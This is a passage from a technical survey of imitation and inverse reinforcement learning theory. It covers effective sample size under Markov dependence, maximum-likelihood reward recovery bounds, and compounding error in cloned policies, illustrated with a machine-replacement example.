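The guarantees for recorded data differ in what counts as one observation. The statistical error in Kang and colleagues' guarantee shrinks as the number of recorded transitions N grows, whereas the debiased confidence intervals depend on the number of trajectories n. The difference matters most when the data are one long log, because each step mostly repeats the previous one.

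### Ten thousand hours of one machine

Suppose an engineer checks a machine every hour. A good machine wears out during the hour with probability 0.01. The engineer never replaces a good machine and replaces a worn one with probability 0.02, so in the long run the machine is worn a third of the time. An analyst wants to estimate this share from a log of 10,000 hours.

Let x_t be 1 if the machine is worn in hour t and 0 otherwise. The correlation between x_t and x_{t+k} is ρᵏ, with ρ = 1 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.97. The variance of the average contains every one of these correlations:

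$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x)=\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big(1+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\big(1-\tfrac{k}{N}\big)\rho^k\Big)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho},$$

where σ² = 2/9 is the variance of a single x_t. The last factor is 1.97/0.03, or about 66, so the 10,000 hours are worth about 150 independent observations. This makes sense because a good spell lasts 100 hours on average and a worn spell 50, and the log therefore contains only about 67 cycles of wear and replacement.

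The standard error of the worn share is 3.8 percentage points. Treating the hours as independent would give 0.5 points, and the resulting "95%" interval would contain the true share 19% of the time.

### When trajectories are not independent either

Treating each trajectory as one observation avoids this problem if the trajectories are independent. Lazzati and Metelli use this assumption to bound the number of trajectories needed to see the expert's action in every state the expert visits. If each of S such states appears in a trajectory with probability at least p, the chance that n trajectories miss some state is at most S(1 − p)ⁿ. With 20 states and p = 0.1, 57 trajectories are enough to cover every state with at least 95% probability. Longer trajectories raise p but require more recorded steps.

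Trajectories from the same person are often not independent. One engineer may dislike replacing machines, and this affects every log that engineer produces. If each person contributes k trajectories and the correlation between two trajectories from the same person is c, the variance of an average rises by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)c. Ziebart and colleagues' 13,000 taxi trips came from only 25 drivers. If c were 0.05 for some feature of the routes, the trips would estimate its average about as precisely as 480 independent trips, and even unlimited trips from these drivers would be no more precise than 500 independent ones. Logs from one session can be correlated in the same way, for example because all the machines ran on a hot day.

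The analyst's rule for when to stop recording can also bias estimates. Suppose each log starts with a worn machine and ends when the engineer replaces it. If the true replacement rate is 2% per step, averaging the share of steps with a replacement over logs gives about 8%, because short logs have a high share and count as much as long ones. Dividing all replacements by all steps gives the right answer. Choosing the next environment based on earlier demonstrations creates a similar dependence, which a later section covers.

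### Cutting a log into blocks

An analyst with only one long log can use the fact that, in most chains, the starting point affects later states less and less over time. Belomestny and colleagues define the mixing time t_mix so that, after k·t_mix steps from any start, the chain's distribution is within a total variation distance of (1/4)ᵏ of its long-run distribution. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. For the hourly machine, t_mix is 46. Other common definitions use slightly different thresholds and give values between 33 and 55.

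Blocking divides the log into stretches long enough for observations one block apart to be almost independent. Shekhtman, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization*, explain that the standard technique can use only one data point per block. They put the required block length at about log(CN/δ)/a when the dependence between observations k steps apart is at most C·exp(−ak). Blocks must be this long to make the remaining dependence negligible across the whole log.

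For the machine with δ = 0.05, each block must be about 375 hours long, which leaves 27 blocks. The true effective sample size for the worn share is about 150, so the proof technique discards most of the information. An analyst who needs only a standard error can do better by averaging all the hours in each block and comparing the block averages.

### Why dependence matters less for a likelihood

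The same log gives a much more precise estimate of the engineer's replacement rate. It contains about 3,333 hours with a worn machine, and in each of them the engineer replaces the machine with probability 0.02, whatever happened before. The standard error of the estimated rate is therefore √(0.02 × 0.98/3,333), or 0.0024, the same as for 3,333 independent decisions.

The general reason is a property of the score, the derivative of a recorded action's log-probability with respect to the parameters w. For any policy,

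$$\sum_a \pi_w(a|s)\,\nabla_w\log\pi_w(a|s)=\nabla_w\sum_a\pi_w(a|s)=\nabla_w 1=0.$$

If the expert chooses actions from π_w, each step's score at w has mean zero given everything recorded before that step's action, so the scores form a martingale difference sequence. Let D_i and D_j be the scores at steps i < j. Given everything recorded before the action at step j, D_i is fixed and D_j has mean zero, so E[D_i D_j] = 0. The covariances are therefore all zero, and the variance of the total score is the sum of the variances of the individual steps, however slowly the states change.

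The argument also holds under the stopping rule in the earlier example, because the decision to stop depends only on the recorded past. Pooling the scores of all steps is the same as dividing the total number of replacements by the total number of steps.

Feature averages don't have this property. The quantity x_t − 1/3 averages zero in the long run, but its expected value in the next hour is 0.65 if the machine is worn now. The covariances between hours are therefore not zero, and they produce the factor of 66.

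An analyst who already knows the wear rate can also calculate the worn share from the replacement rate. With an estimated replacement rate q, the share is 0.01/(0.01 + q), and its standard error is 2.7 percentage points instead of 3.8. This removes the half of the variance that comes from the random timing of wear. The other half remains because a small change in the policy has a large effect on a slow chain. Replacing 3% of worn machines an hour instead of 2% lowers the worn share from 33% to 25%. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, note that an error of ε in the policy can cause an error of order t_mix·ε in the long-run state distribution.

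An analyst can estimate the dynamics in much the same way as the policy. Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, use the fact that the next states recorded after successive visits to the same state are independent and identically distributed. This approach doesn't require a mixing time, but it does require enough visits to rare states. The number of visits in a log of fixed length also depends on the transitions recorded in it, so in their proof they count visits only up to a preset number.

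### Two limits of the martingale argument

The score has mean zero given the past only if the model is correct. Suppose another engineer is sometimes cautious, replacing 60% of worn machines, and sometimes lax, replacing 20%. The two moods are equally common, and the mood changes between successive decisions with probability 0.015. A model with a single replacement rate fits the average of 40%, but during a cautious spell its scores are positive on average for many decisions in a row. The variance of the fitted rate is then about 12 times what it would be for independent decisions. Recording the mood and including it in the model would remove this inflation.

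Dependence also affects which states appear in the log. If the hourly log covers only 100 hours and starts with a good machine, there is a 37% chance that the machine never wears out during that time, which leaves no data on what the engineer does with worn machines. This problem hardly matters in a log of 10,000 hours, where the number of worn hours has a mean of 3,300 and a standard deviation of about 380.

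Methods that match state frequencies pay the full price of dependence. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, trains a learner with a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in a deterministic expert's log and 0 for all others. The proof first bounds the expected total variation distance between the observed and long-run state frequencies by

$$\sqrt{\frac{8\,|S|\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{N}}.$$

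For the 10,000-hour log this is 0.23, while the actual expected error is about 0.03. Ciosek then shows that

$$N\;\ge\;\max\Big(800\,|S|,\;450\log\frac2\delta\Big)\,\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^3}{\eta^2}$$

steps are enough for the learner's long-run behaviour to be within η of the expert's. One factor of t_mix comes from the dependence in the log. The other two arise because a learner that leaves the recorded pairs may need about a mixing time to get back to normal, which multiplies the error by t_mix, and the sample size grows with the square of that error. With 20 states, t_mix = 10 and η = 0.1, the bound is 1.6 billion steps.

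### Maximum likelihood on one long log

Belomestny and colleagues give the most detailed analysis of reward recovery from a single Markov chain. Their method has two stages. It first estimates the expert's policy by penalised maximum likelihood,

$$\hat\pi\in\arg\min_{\pi\in\mathcal F}\Big[-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^N\log\pi(a_t|s_t)+\mathrm{pen}(\pi)\Big],$$

where 𝓕 is a class of policies and pen(π) is any non-negative penalty. It then applies their least-squares rule to π̂, which gives an estimate of the canonical reward.

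The analysis relies on three main assumptions. First, the chain mixes as described above, and the log is at least 2t_mix steps long. Second, every policy in the class gives every action a probability of at least α. Third, the logarithm of the covering number at precision ε is at most D log(Λ/ε), where D is roughly the number of parameters and Λ is a constant.

Let 𝒦(π) be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the expert's action probabilities to those of π, over the states the expert visits in the long run. Let Δ be the smallest value of 𝒦(π) + pen(π) in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant,

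$$\mathcal K(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\Big(\sqrt{\Delta}+\sqrt{\frac{C_N\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{N}}\Big)^2.$$

For a log that starts from the long-run distribution,

$$C_N=\Big(D\log\frac{1+\Lambda N/t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{\alpha}+\log\frac{\sqrt2}{\delta}\Big)\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+2\Big).$$

This is an oracle inequality, meaning that it compares the estimate with the best policy someone with perfect knowledge could choose from the class. If the class contains the expert and there is no penalty, Δ is zero and the divergence shrinks like t_mix/N, apart from logarithmic factors, compared with 1/N for independent decisions.

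The proof compares π̂ with the best policy in the class, π̄. On the sample, π̂ does at least as well as π̄ once the penalties are included. The proof must then bound how far the sample average of log(π̄/π̂) can be from its long-run mean. Two policies with small divergences from the expert give similar probabilities to most actions, so the variance of this log-ratio is at most 2(log(1/α) + 2) times the sum of their divergences. The noise in measuring the divergence therefore shrinks as the divergence does, which produces a fast rate. The mixing time enters through a version of Bernstein's inequality for Markov chains, whose variance term is about 16t_mix times as large as the one for independent data.

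The error in the reward follows almost immediately. The true and estimated canonical rewards come from λ log π and λ log π̂ by the same projection, and a projection never increases the distance between two functions. Therefore

$$\|\hat R-R_{\mathrm{LS}}\|^2\;\le\;\lambda^2\,\|\log\hat\pi-\log\pi\|^2\;\le\;\lambda^2\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+2\Big)\,\mathcal K(\hat\pi),$$

where the norms average over the expert's long-run state-action pairs. No factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears, so a long planning horizon doesn't amplify the error.

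However, the projection uses the true dynamics and the expert's true state distribution. When both are unknown, Belomestny and colleagues approximate the dynamics with a finite set of basis functions and estimate the projection step by step from a second, independent log of the same length. The bound for this computable version adds an approximation error and a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9.

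The constants in the proof are also large. For a two-parameter class that contains the expert, with α = 0.01, δ = 0.05, t_mix = 46 and 10,000 steps, they give a bound of about 220 nats, although the divergence cannot exceed log(1/α), or about 4.6 nats. Large-sample theory predicts an average divergence of about 0.0001 nats.

### Smooth rewards and a lower bound

An analyst may not know a suitable parametric form for the policy. Belomestny and colleagues therefore also consider Q-functions that are only known to be smooth in d continuous state variables. Let ν be the degree of smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives that exist. A sparse neural network needs on the order of ε^(−d/ν) parameters to approximate such a function to within ε. More parameters reduce the approximation error but raise the estimation error, and the best compromise gives

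$$\|\hat R-R_{\mathrm{LS}}\|^2\;\lesssim\;\Big(\frac{\lambda^2|A|\,t_{\mathrm{mix}}}{N}\Big)^{\frac{2\nu}{d+2\nu}}$$

up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. With ν = 2 and four state variables, halving the squared error takes four times the data. With ten variables it takes 11 times the data.

They also prove that no estimator can improve on the exponent 2ν/(d + 2ν), even if the analyst knows the shaping function. The proof builds many policies that differ only by small bumps in separate regions of the state space. The divergence between the distributions of N-step logs under two of these policies is the sum, over steps, of the expected divergence between their action probabilities. An N-step log therefore carries too little information to identify all the bumps.

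The lower bound does not contain t_mix, so the upper bound could be too large by a power of t_mix. The lower bound can't show whether it is, because it assumes that the transition density between any two states lies between two positive constants, which makes the chain mix quickly. For slowly mixing chains, the martingale argument suggests that, with a correctly specified likelihood, the log must be long enough to include all the important states, after which the error should shrink much as it does with independent decisions.

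A result for linear regression follows this pattern. Tu, Frostig and Soltanolkotabi (2022) report in *Learning from many trajectories* that when the linear model is correct and the data come from one mixing chain, the best possible error matches the rate for independent examples once the chain is longer than roughly t_mix times the number of inputs.

### Many trajectories that never mix

Some behaviour never settles into a long-run distribution. Shekhtman and colleagues give human dialogue and periodic walking gaits as examples. A single recording of such a process may not be enough, however long it is, but many independent recordings can be.

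Tu and colleagues study linear regression with d inputs and n trajectories of T steps each. They prove that if n is at least of order d, the worst-case prediction error is of order d/(nT), the same as for nT independent examples. The trajectories don't have to mix, but their inputs have to vary in every direction. With fewer trajectories, the error can be of order d²/(n²T), which is worse by a factor of d/n. They prove this using a simple system whose state does not return to any typical value.

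For example, suppose d = 20 and the analyst can record 10,000 steps. Ignoring constants, a hundred trajectories of 100 steps give an error of 0.002, while five trajectories of 2,000 steps can give 0.008. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the error is measured over a new trajectory as long as those in the training data, and predicting 2,000 steps is a different task from predicting 100. Tu and colleagues therefore also compare the long trajectories with data that have the same distribution at each step but no dependence between steps. These data still give an error of 0.002.

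Shekhtman and colleagues extend the idea to maximum likelihood. Before their work, general proofs gave an effective sample size of n, or of nT divided by the mixing time if each trajectory mixes. They obtain nT, up to logarithmic factors, in two stages. First they treat each trajectory as one observation and show that the squared Hellinger distance between the fitted and true distributions of whole trajectories shrinks like 1/n. Then they use the fact that, close to the true parameters θ*, this distance is approximately

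$$\tfrac14\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^{\top} I\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

where I is the Fisher information of a whole trajectory. This information is a sum over steps, so it usually grows in proportion to T, and the squared parameter error then shrinks like 1/(nT).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate includes the same gain implicitly, because it bounds a parameter error weighted by the curvature of a whole trajectory. When that curvature grows with T, longer demonstrations make the estimated weights more precise, even though only n appears in the rate.

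Shekhtman and colleagues' theory requires a correct model and enough trajectories for the approximation above to hold. They illustrate it with a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability θ and otherwise switches. Ignoring constants, their error bound requires at least log(T/(μδ))/(θ(1−θ))² trajectories, where μ is a known lower limit on both θ and 1 − θ. For θ = 0.985, which again gives an autocorrelation of 0.97, with T = 100, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 56,000 trajectories. If the analyst instead counts how often the chain switches, the error shrinks at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound applies from about 200 steps in total. The method is more useful for models without such a shortcut. Their other examples include a mixture of Markov chains and a simple attention model, but not inverse reinforcement learning.

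### When the mixing time is unknown

Bounds with t_mix in them help an analyst plan only if t_mix is known. Zahavy and colleagues cite a general result by which estimating the quantities that determine it, to within a relative error of ε, takes on the order of

$$\frac{t_{\mathrm{mix}}^2\,\max(t_{\mathrm{mix}},\,|S|/p_{\min})}{\varepsilon^2\,p_{\min}}$$

steps, where p_min is the long-run share of the rarest state. For the hourly machine and ε = 0.5, this is about two million steps. With two states, the analyst can simply estimate the wear and replacement rates from the log, which determines how quickly the correlation fades to within about 10%. This shortcut is not available for a chain with thousands of states.

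Zahavy and colleagues avoid estimating the mixing time by using coupling from the past, which simulates the chain from every state and merges simulations when they meet. It extends the simulations further back in time until all of them have merged, which produces an exact draw from the long-run distribution. In a small test with a mixing time of 4, running the chain for a guessed 2 or 4 steps gave biased estimates of the average reward. A guess of 30 steps removed most of the bias but needed far more simulation than coupling did.

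One draw takes on the order of t_mix·|S| steps. With ten features and δ = 0.05, estimating the feature averages accurately enough to keep the error in the learned policy's average reward within 0.1 takes about 10,800 draws. The procedure also requires the expert's action in any state the simulation reaches, which Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge may be tedious for an expert to provide. In their alternative, the expert provides two trajectories in each round of learning, both starting from a state that the learner visits. One begins with the learner's action and the other with the expert's, and both then follow the expert's policy until they meet. The difference between their feature totals is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the two policies' feature averages.

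### Splitting, resampling and reporting

Dependence can make a validation score misleading. Suppose a flexible model of the engineer who is sometimes cautious and sometimes lax uses the date as an input. If the analyst holds out randomly chosen decisions, the model can infer the engineer's mood at the time from neighbouring decisions in the training data, and its log loss on worn machines could fall to about 0.59 nats per decision. In a new month the model has no neighbouring decisions to learn from, and the best it can do without knowing the mood is 0.67.

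The held-out data should therefore differ from the training data in the same way that the cases where the reward will be used differ from it. An analyst who wants to predict how other engineers behave should hold out all the data from some engineers, while one who wants to predict more behaviour from the same engineer should hold out whole trajectories. With a single log, the analyst can train on the earlier part and test on the later part, leaving a gap of several mixing times between them. The same rule applies when a method fits two models on separate data, as the debiased estimator in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* does.

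To estimate standard errors, the analyst can resample whole trajectories, or whole people if each person contributed several trajectories. A single log has to be resampled in blocks, and short blocks miss much of the correlation. The table shows approximate results for the worn share in the 10,000-hour log.

| Block length | Number of blocks | Standard error, as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|
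| 1 hour | 10,000 | 12% |
| 24 hours | 417 | 54% |
| 46 hours | 217 | 68% |
| 500 hours | 20 | 97% |

Even blocks as long as the mixing time give a standard error that is a third too small. Blocks of 500 hours nearly remove the bias, but there are only 20 of them, so the estimated standard error is imprecise. A practical approach is to lengthen the blocks until the standard error stops rising. If it is still rising when only a few blocks are left, the log is too short for a reliable standard error.

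An estimate's effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same standard error. Researchers should report it separately for each important estimate, alongside the numbers of people, trajectories and steps. The hourly log has an effective sample size of about 150 for the worn share and 3,300 for the replacement rate, so a single figure would be wrong for at least one of them.

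## When the learned policy reaches states the expert did not

Correlation between recorded steps limits how much information a log provides about the expert. A separate problem arises only when the learned policy runs, because its training states came from the expert but its own actions determine which states it reaches next.

Suppose a worn machine breaks if the engineer keeps it, and a broken machine works again only after the manufacturer rebuilds it. The engineer always replaces worn machines, so the logs contain no broken machines or rebuilds. A policy cloned from these logs may still keep a worn machine once in a thousand steps. The machine then breaks, and the policy has to act in a state that is not in its data. If it never orders a rebuild, it earns nothing for the rest of the task. Researchers call this problem compounding error.

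### How a small error grows with the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the task has H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Then ε_t is the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the expert at step t, measured in the states the expert visits, and ε is the average of ε_t over the H steps.

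Until its first mistake, the learned policy visits the same states as the expert. The first mistake therefore comes at step t with probability at most ε_t, and the probability of any mistake at all is at most the sum of these, Hε. A mistake can cost no more than the entire return, which is at most H. Hence

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;H\varepsilon\times H\;=\;\varepsilon H^2.$$

If ε is the same at every step and the first mistake spoils that step and every later one, the expected loss is the sum of (H − t + 1)ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) over all steps t. The table gives this loss for ε = 0.001, next to the loss when each mistake spoils only the step on which it happens.

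| Horizon H | Loss if the first mistake is permanent | Loss if each mistake costs one step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

The original two-state machine is close to the last column. An otherwise optimal engineer loses at most 0.69 from one wrong action, because the next few decisions correct it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) turns this into a bound. Let u be the largest possible loss from one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The argument compares policies that follow the learner for t steps and the expert from then on. Moving the switch one step later changes a single decision, which adds a loss of at most u times the probability that the learner gets it wrong. Summing over all H steps gives a total loss of at most uHε.

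In this bound ε is the error in the states the learner visits, which can't be measured from the expert's logs. The DAgger algorithm in the same paper therefore runs the current policy, asks the expert what to do in every state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. In the breakable-machine example, the expert would say "rebuild" the first time the policy broke a machine. DAgger did better than earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros.

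### From error rates to numbers of demonstrations

The bound εH² is tight for a given ε, but ε depends on the data. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out that cloning makes no mistakes after one trajectory in the example Ross and Bagnell used to show tightness. They ask instead how small the loss can be after n trajectories, when the right action may differ from step to step.

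For a deterministic expert, cloning makes mistakes only in states that are missing from the demonstrations at the current step. A state that the expert visits at step t with probability p is missing from all n trajectories at that step with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore contributes p(1 − p)ⁿ to the error, which is at most about 0.37/n for any p. With |S| states, ε is at most 0.37|S|/n, and the expected loss is at most 0.37|S|H²/n. For 20 states, 100 steps and 10,000 trajectories, this bound on the loss is 7.4 out of a possible 100.

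Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order |S|H²/n in the worst case, even if it queries the expert during n episodes of its own, as DAgger does. Some states will not come up in any of these episodes, so the learner knows neither what the expert would do there nor where each action leads. In the hard examples, wrong actions in such states cannot be undone. Querying the expert helps more when mistakes can be undone, as the bound uHε suggests.

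Knowing the dynamics does help. Rajaraman and colleagues give a method that copies the expert in recorded states. Elsewhere it uses the dynamics to choose actions that make the policy's visits match the expert's. For a deterministic expert its loss is at most of order

$$\min\Big(\frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{n},\;H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{n}}\Big).$$

With the numbers above, the guarantee improves from 20 to 2, ignoring constants. Their lower bound for known dynamics, |S|H/n, is 0.2, so a better method may exist.

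### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning with the log loss can escape the H² altogether. The argument is easiest to follow when the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic. Consider a candidate that would depart from the expert somewhere along a fresh trajectory with probability p. It agrees with all n recorded trajectories with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). By the union bound over a class Π of candidates that includes the expert, with probability at least 1 − δ every candidate that fits all the logs has

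$$p\;\le\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If the total reward of a trajectory lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most R times the probability that the policy departs from the expert during a run. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most 1% of runs, regardless of their length.

The log loss extends this to candidates that randomise. The squared Hellinger distance between the expert's distribution over trajectories, P, and the learner's, Q, is

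$$D^2=\sum_\tau\big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\big)^2.$$

Let W be the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to the expert's actions along an expert trajectory. For a deterministic expert, D² equals the average of 2(1 − √W). The probability that the learner departs from the expert somewhere is the average of 1 − W. This is at most D², because 1 − W = (1 − √W)(1 + √W) ≤ 2(1 − √W). Maximum likelihood over n trajectories makes D² at most 2log(|Π|/δ)/n, so the guarantee is the same as before up to a factor of 2.

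This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's εH² bound. A longer trajectory contains more decisions, so it has more chances to expose a wrong candidate. If n trajectories hold the departure probability at p, the error per step is about p/H, which cancels one factor of H in εH². The other factor remains in R if the total reward grows with the horizon.

The policy class also must not grow with the horizon. The two-state machine has four deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step. If the rule may change from step to step, a 100-step task has 2²⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and log |Π| is 139 instead of 1.4. Rajaraman and colleagues' setting allows such changes, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H and the quadratic penalty returns.

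Two further conditions matter. The expert must be in the class, and the 1/n rate is for deterministic experts. If the expert randomises, the guarantee includes a term that shrinks like 1/√n, since even with one decision per trajectory the estimated action frequencies are off by that much. (Rajaraman and colleagues get a rate close to 1/n for such experts because they average the loss over possible datasets, and gains and losses from these errors cancel.)

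Foster, Block and Misra tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As the horizon grew, the performance gap did not grow on the robot and shrank slightly on the game. A task in which mistakes are easy to undo would give a similar result, so the experiments are consistent with the argument but do not rule out this other explanation.

### What learning a reward adds

A learned reward lets the learner account for the consequences of its mistakes. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes imitation as matching moments, which are expected totals of functions of the state and action, such as Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations. Methods differ in where they compare the learner's moments with the expert's.

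Behavioral cloning and related methods compare the policy's actions with the expert's only in the states the expert visited. Suppose the task has 100 steps and the measured error, averaged over those steps, is 0.001. A policy could have this error and still break the machine on the first step with probability 0.1, provided it matches the expert on the other 99 recorded steps. If a broken machine adds a loss of 1 at every step, the expected loss is about 10.

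Min-max inverse reinforcement learning compares reward totals along the learner's own rollouts. In these rollouts, a machine that breaks on the first step is broken in nearly all of the 100 steps, so a reward that penalises broken machines always detects the breakage. The same measured error of 0.001 therefore limits the breakage probability to about 0.001 and the loss to about 0.1. In general, Swamy and colleagues prove losses of order εH² for the first approach and εH for the second, and give examples that attain both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n rate for min-max fitting also concerns whole trajectories, so it already covers the learner's rollouts.

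The comparison favours reward matching because it holds the measured error fixed. When mistakes are permanent, keeping the rollout error at ε can require a policy whose error per decision shrinks like 1/H. Reward matching is also harder to optimise. In a tree-shaped task with two actions and 20 steps, a learner that matches rewards may have to search about a million action sequences, while a cloning method has 40 state-action pairs to consider. Reward matching also requires an accurate simulator or permission to practise in the real environment.

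In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on simulated robots, a reward-matching method learned a good policy for HalfCheetah from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed. With enough data, cloning performed as well on both robots they tested. They took this as a sign that the learner's states differ little from the expert's in these tasks.

Learning a reward can also require fewer demonstrations because there can be far fewer rewards than policies to choose from. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe cloning as choosing from a class of policies and inverse reinforcement learning as choosing from a class of rewards, each of which implies a policy. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of machine with known wear rates, and the engineer replaces a worn machine only if a new one of that kind would last long enough to pay for itself. An analyst who clones this rule has to learn 1,000 separate yes-or-no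 decisions, so log |Π| is 693. An analyst who knows everything about the reward except the replacement cost, and considers 100 possible costs, has at most 100 policies to choose from.

The bound for deterministic policies implies that about 7,000 trajectories are enough to keep the chance of departing from the expert below 10% in the first case. About 76 are enough in the second case if one of the 100 costs reproduces the engineer's rule. The reduction comes from knowing the wear rates and the form of the reward. An analyst could get the same reduction by using cloning to choose directly among the 100 policies those costs produce.

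If the engineer's rule is "replace the machine when the warning light comes on", the policy is already simple, so learning the reward behind it would add work and assumptions but hardly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. A planner can still use a reward to decide what to do after a mistake. For example, if the analyst knows what a good machine earns and gets the price of a rebuild from the manufacturer, the planner can work out whether to rebuild a broken machine, even though the logs contain no example.

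### Learners that cannot copy the expert

More data can't remove compounding error if the learner can't do what the expert does. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human drivers who understand hand gestures at a junction that a self-driving car can't recognise. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it needs to find out which ones are serious.

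Suppose a worn machine rattles in 10% of steps and breaks only if the engineer keeps it while it is rattling. The engineer hears the rattle and replaces the machine in time. A learner without a microphone receives only "worn, keep" in 90% of cases and "worn, replace" in the rest. Always keeping worn machines agrees with the engineer most often, but it eventually breaks every machine. The policy that minimises log loss keeps worn machines at random 90% of the time, so it breaks the machine in 9% of worn steps. Replacing every worn machine would prevent all breakages, but cloning does not select this policy because it disagrees with the engineer 90% of the time. Under reward matching, the learner's rollouts would contain many broken machines and the expert's would contain none, so the learned reward would penalise breakage and push the learner towards replacing machines early.

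Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that demonstrations can still be used efficiently here if the dynamics are known. Their method picks the policy whose occupancy measure, as a share of steps, is closest to the expert's. Its performance gap is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\|d^\pi-d^{\pi_E}\|_1$$

plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N. If the closest policy's occupancy differs from the expert's by 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.6, and no amount of data reduces it.

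Searching for such a policy can take too long, so practical methods often start the learner's practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations. This works well when the learner can copy the expert, but otherwise the learner may practise from states it could never reach by itself. For example, a robot might be able to finish a backflip from halfway but be unable to get that far. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues recommend adding starting states from other data, such as the robot's own imperfect attempts. They prove that the benefit depends on how well these states cover the ones that the learner's best available policy would visit, and their experiments on simulated robots support this.

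### Continuous actions

The guarantee for the log loss relies on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly most of the time. This is reasonable when there are only two actions but impossible when the action is a steering angle, because a learner that steers 10.01 degrees instead of 10 has already departed from the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learner can estimate a smooth function to within 1/n from n examples and still match it exactly almost nowhere. The departure probability is then 1 for any n, which makes the bound uninformative.

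They go on to show that small errors can grow exponentially, even if the system settles down by itself when left alone. Their construction uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In one version, the state has two coordinates, x and y, and the expert keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations don't show how the expert would correct an error in x. Suppose the learner copies what the expert does about y and responds to an error in x by adding ax to the next state. The error is then multiplied at each step by

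$$1.2+a\ \text{ in the first system,}\qquad -0.95+a\ \text{ in the second.}$$

The expert removes the error immediately by using a = −1.2 in the first system and a = 0.95 in the second. For a learner that can't tell the systems apart, the best worst-case choice is a = −0.125, which multiplies the size of the error by 1.075 in both. An error of 0.001 then grows to 1 in about 96 steps. Doing nothing would be safe, because an error in x shrinks by itself in the second system, and an interaction between x and y brings it back down in the first. The learner cancels that interaction by copying the expert's response to y.

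The general theorem covers smooth policies whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some stable systems, any such policy has a loss at least proportional to 1.05^H times the best achievable error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling. If the system may be unstable without the expert, the factor is 2^H for every type of policy. Both results depend only on the learner being limited to demonstrations, so they apply to inverse reinforcement learning without interaction as well as to cloning.

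Simchowitz and colleagues ran several methods on their stable example, a system designed to be difficult. As they trained a policy by ordinary cloning, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its cost in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments with a walking robot, which also has continuous actions, the gap didn't grow with the horizon.

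There are several ways around the lower bound. An analyst who knows the dynamics can restrict the search to policies that keep the system stable. If the expert's states are spread out in every direction, for instance because someone added small random disturbances during the demonstrations, the loss from plain cloning of a stabilising expert grows only in proportion to H. In the stable example, diffusion policies, which draw actions from a learned distribution of almost any shape, did better than ordinary cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, did better still and avoided exponential growth.

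*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that a delayed policy, which predicts the expert's action from an earlier state, reduces compounding error by exactly as much as chunking does. Making fewer decisions, one proposed explanation for chunking's benefit, is therefore not necessary for this reduction.

### Telling compounding error from a shortage of data

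The same work bounds the performance gap by C(H)·ε, where ε is the error on fresh demonstrations and C(H) is the factor by which the environment magnifies it. This bound can be large because too little data makes ε large or because compounding makes C(H) large. More demonstrations lower ε in either case, so an improvement after collecting more data doesn't show which was the problem.

An analyst can tell a poorly fitted policy from compounding errors by comparing the held-out error, ε, with the loss in rollouts of different lengths. The held-out data should be whole trajectories, because recorded steps are correlated. If ε is high and the loss grows roughly in proportion to the horizon, the policy needs more or better training data. If ε is low but the loss grows much faster than the horizon, errors are compounding. For example, with ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, isolated mistakes would lose about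 0.1 steps per run, so a loss of five steps points to compounding. When the true reward is unknown, the analyst can count visits to states that the expert never reaches, such as those with a broken machine.

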